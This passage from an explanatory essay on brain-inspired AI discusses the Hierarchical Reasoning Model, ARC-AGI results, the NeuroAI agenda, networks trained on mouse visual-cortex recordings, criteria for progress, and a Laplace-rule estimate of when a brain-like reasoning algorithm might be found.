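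HRM also learns each puzzle differently from a person, who can look at three examples and work out the rule on the spot. HRM trains on altered copies of the examples, which are paired with a label for the puzzle. When it has to answer, it receives only the new grid and the label, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it has never seen.

General-purpose models soon overtook these small networks. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto, July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a special setup. A high score on these puzzles is therefore not evidence of a brain-like design.

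### NeuroAI and models trained on recordings

NeuroAI is a broader programme in which neuroscience and AI inform each other. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda from a workshop held in August 2025. One concern is that language models learn on only one timescale. Training changes a model's connections slowly and expensively, and they then stay fixed while people use the model. A brain keeps learning over seconds, hours and years, and consolidates new memories during sleep with little damage to old ones. Fellous and colleagues want AI systems that can do the same.

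They also hypothesise that a machine needs a body, real or simulated, to become generally intelligent. Their main argument is that every agent people agree is intelligent has one. This is weak evidence, because those agents are all animals and share many other features that a machine might not need. Byrnes expects videos, books and virtual environments to provide nearly all the necessary experience.

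Researchers who follow this agenda treat AI models as possible models of human thought as well as products. An engineer builds a proposed method into a program, and neuroscientists test what it predicts about the brain. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, for example, predicted how place cells would change between rooms. Researchers can also train a network to reproduce neural recordings without starting from a theory.

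In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and others published a network of this second kind in *Nature*. They trained it to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching natural videos. It then predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training, including noise patterns and moving dots. This is a harder test than most comparisons between models and brains, which use new examples of a familiar kind of stimulus. The network also needed little extra data to predict activity in a new mouse.

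A network that passes this test can stand in for the visual cortex in some experiments, since researchers can show it millions of images and see which ones excite a given neuron. But they then have to explain both the network and the cortex, because the network may compute the same responses in a different way. The network also covers only vision. To learn about reasoning, researchers could train a similar network on recordings from the mice that inferred a reward from a sound, and test it on an inference of a different form.

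### What would count as progress

Each of these proposals needs a test that a machine using a different method would probably fail:

| Proposal | A result that would count as progress on reasoning |
|---|---|
| Byrnes's learning algorithm | A program that starts with no knowledge and learns to reason from about as much experience as a child has |
| Thousand Brains | The modules that recognise objects also learn an ordering from separate facts and infer relations nobody taught them |
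| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | The two-speed design beats rivals given equal computation, and solves new puzzles from their examples without retraining |
| Models trained on recordings | A network predicts neural activity in an unfamiliar inference task, and what happens when researchers silence some of the neurons |

Only the last of these would bear directly on the brain's method. The others would show that an idea from neuroscience is useful, but engineers would still have to compare the program's workings with a brain's.

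Forecasters can use falling costs to estimate when a brain map will become affordable, but they can't date these results that way because nobody knows how much work it will take to find a missing algorithm. A year of failed attempts may bring researchers no closer to it.

One crude substitute is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes nothing about a problem except how long people have failed to solve it. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

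*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If the search for a brain-like algorithm began with the field of AI in the mid-1950s, it had failed for about 70 years when Byrnes made his forecast in 2025, and the chance of success within 25 years was 25/96, or 26%. If the serious search began with the rise of deep learning in 2012, the chance was 25/39, or 64%. The choice of starting year is arbitrary, but it changes the forecast from "probably not" to "probably". Ten more years without success would lower the 64% to 51%, whereas a forecast based on a falling cost would become more favorable with time.

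Byrnes compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had also long eluded researchers. By 2025 mathematicians had been trying for 166 years, so Laplace's rule gave a 1.2% chance of a proof within two years. A mathematician working with a language model found one in less than a year and a half. A long record of failure can stop being a good guide to the chance of success when researchers get better tools, and people looking for the brain's algorithm now have the same tools.
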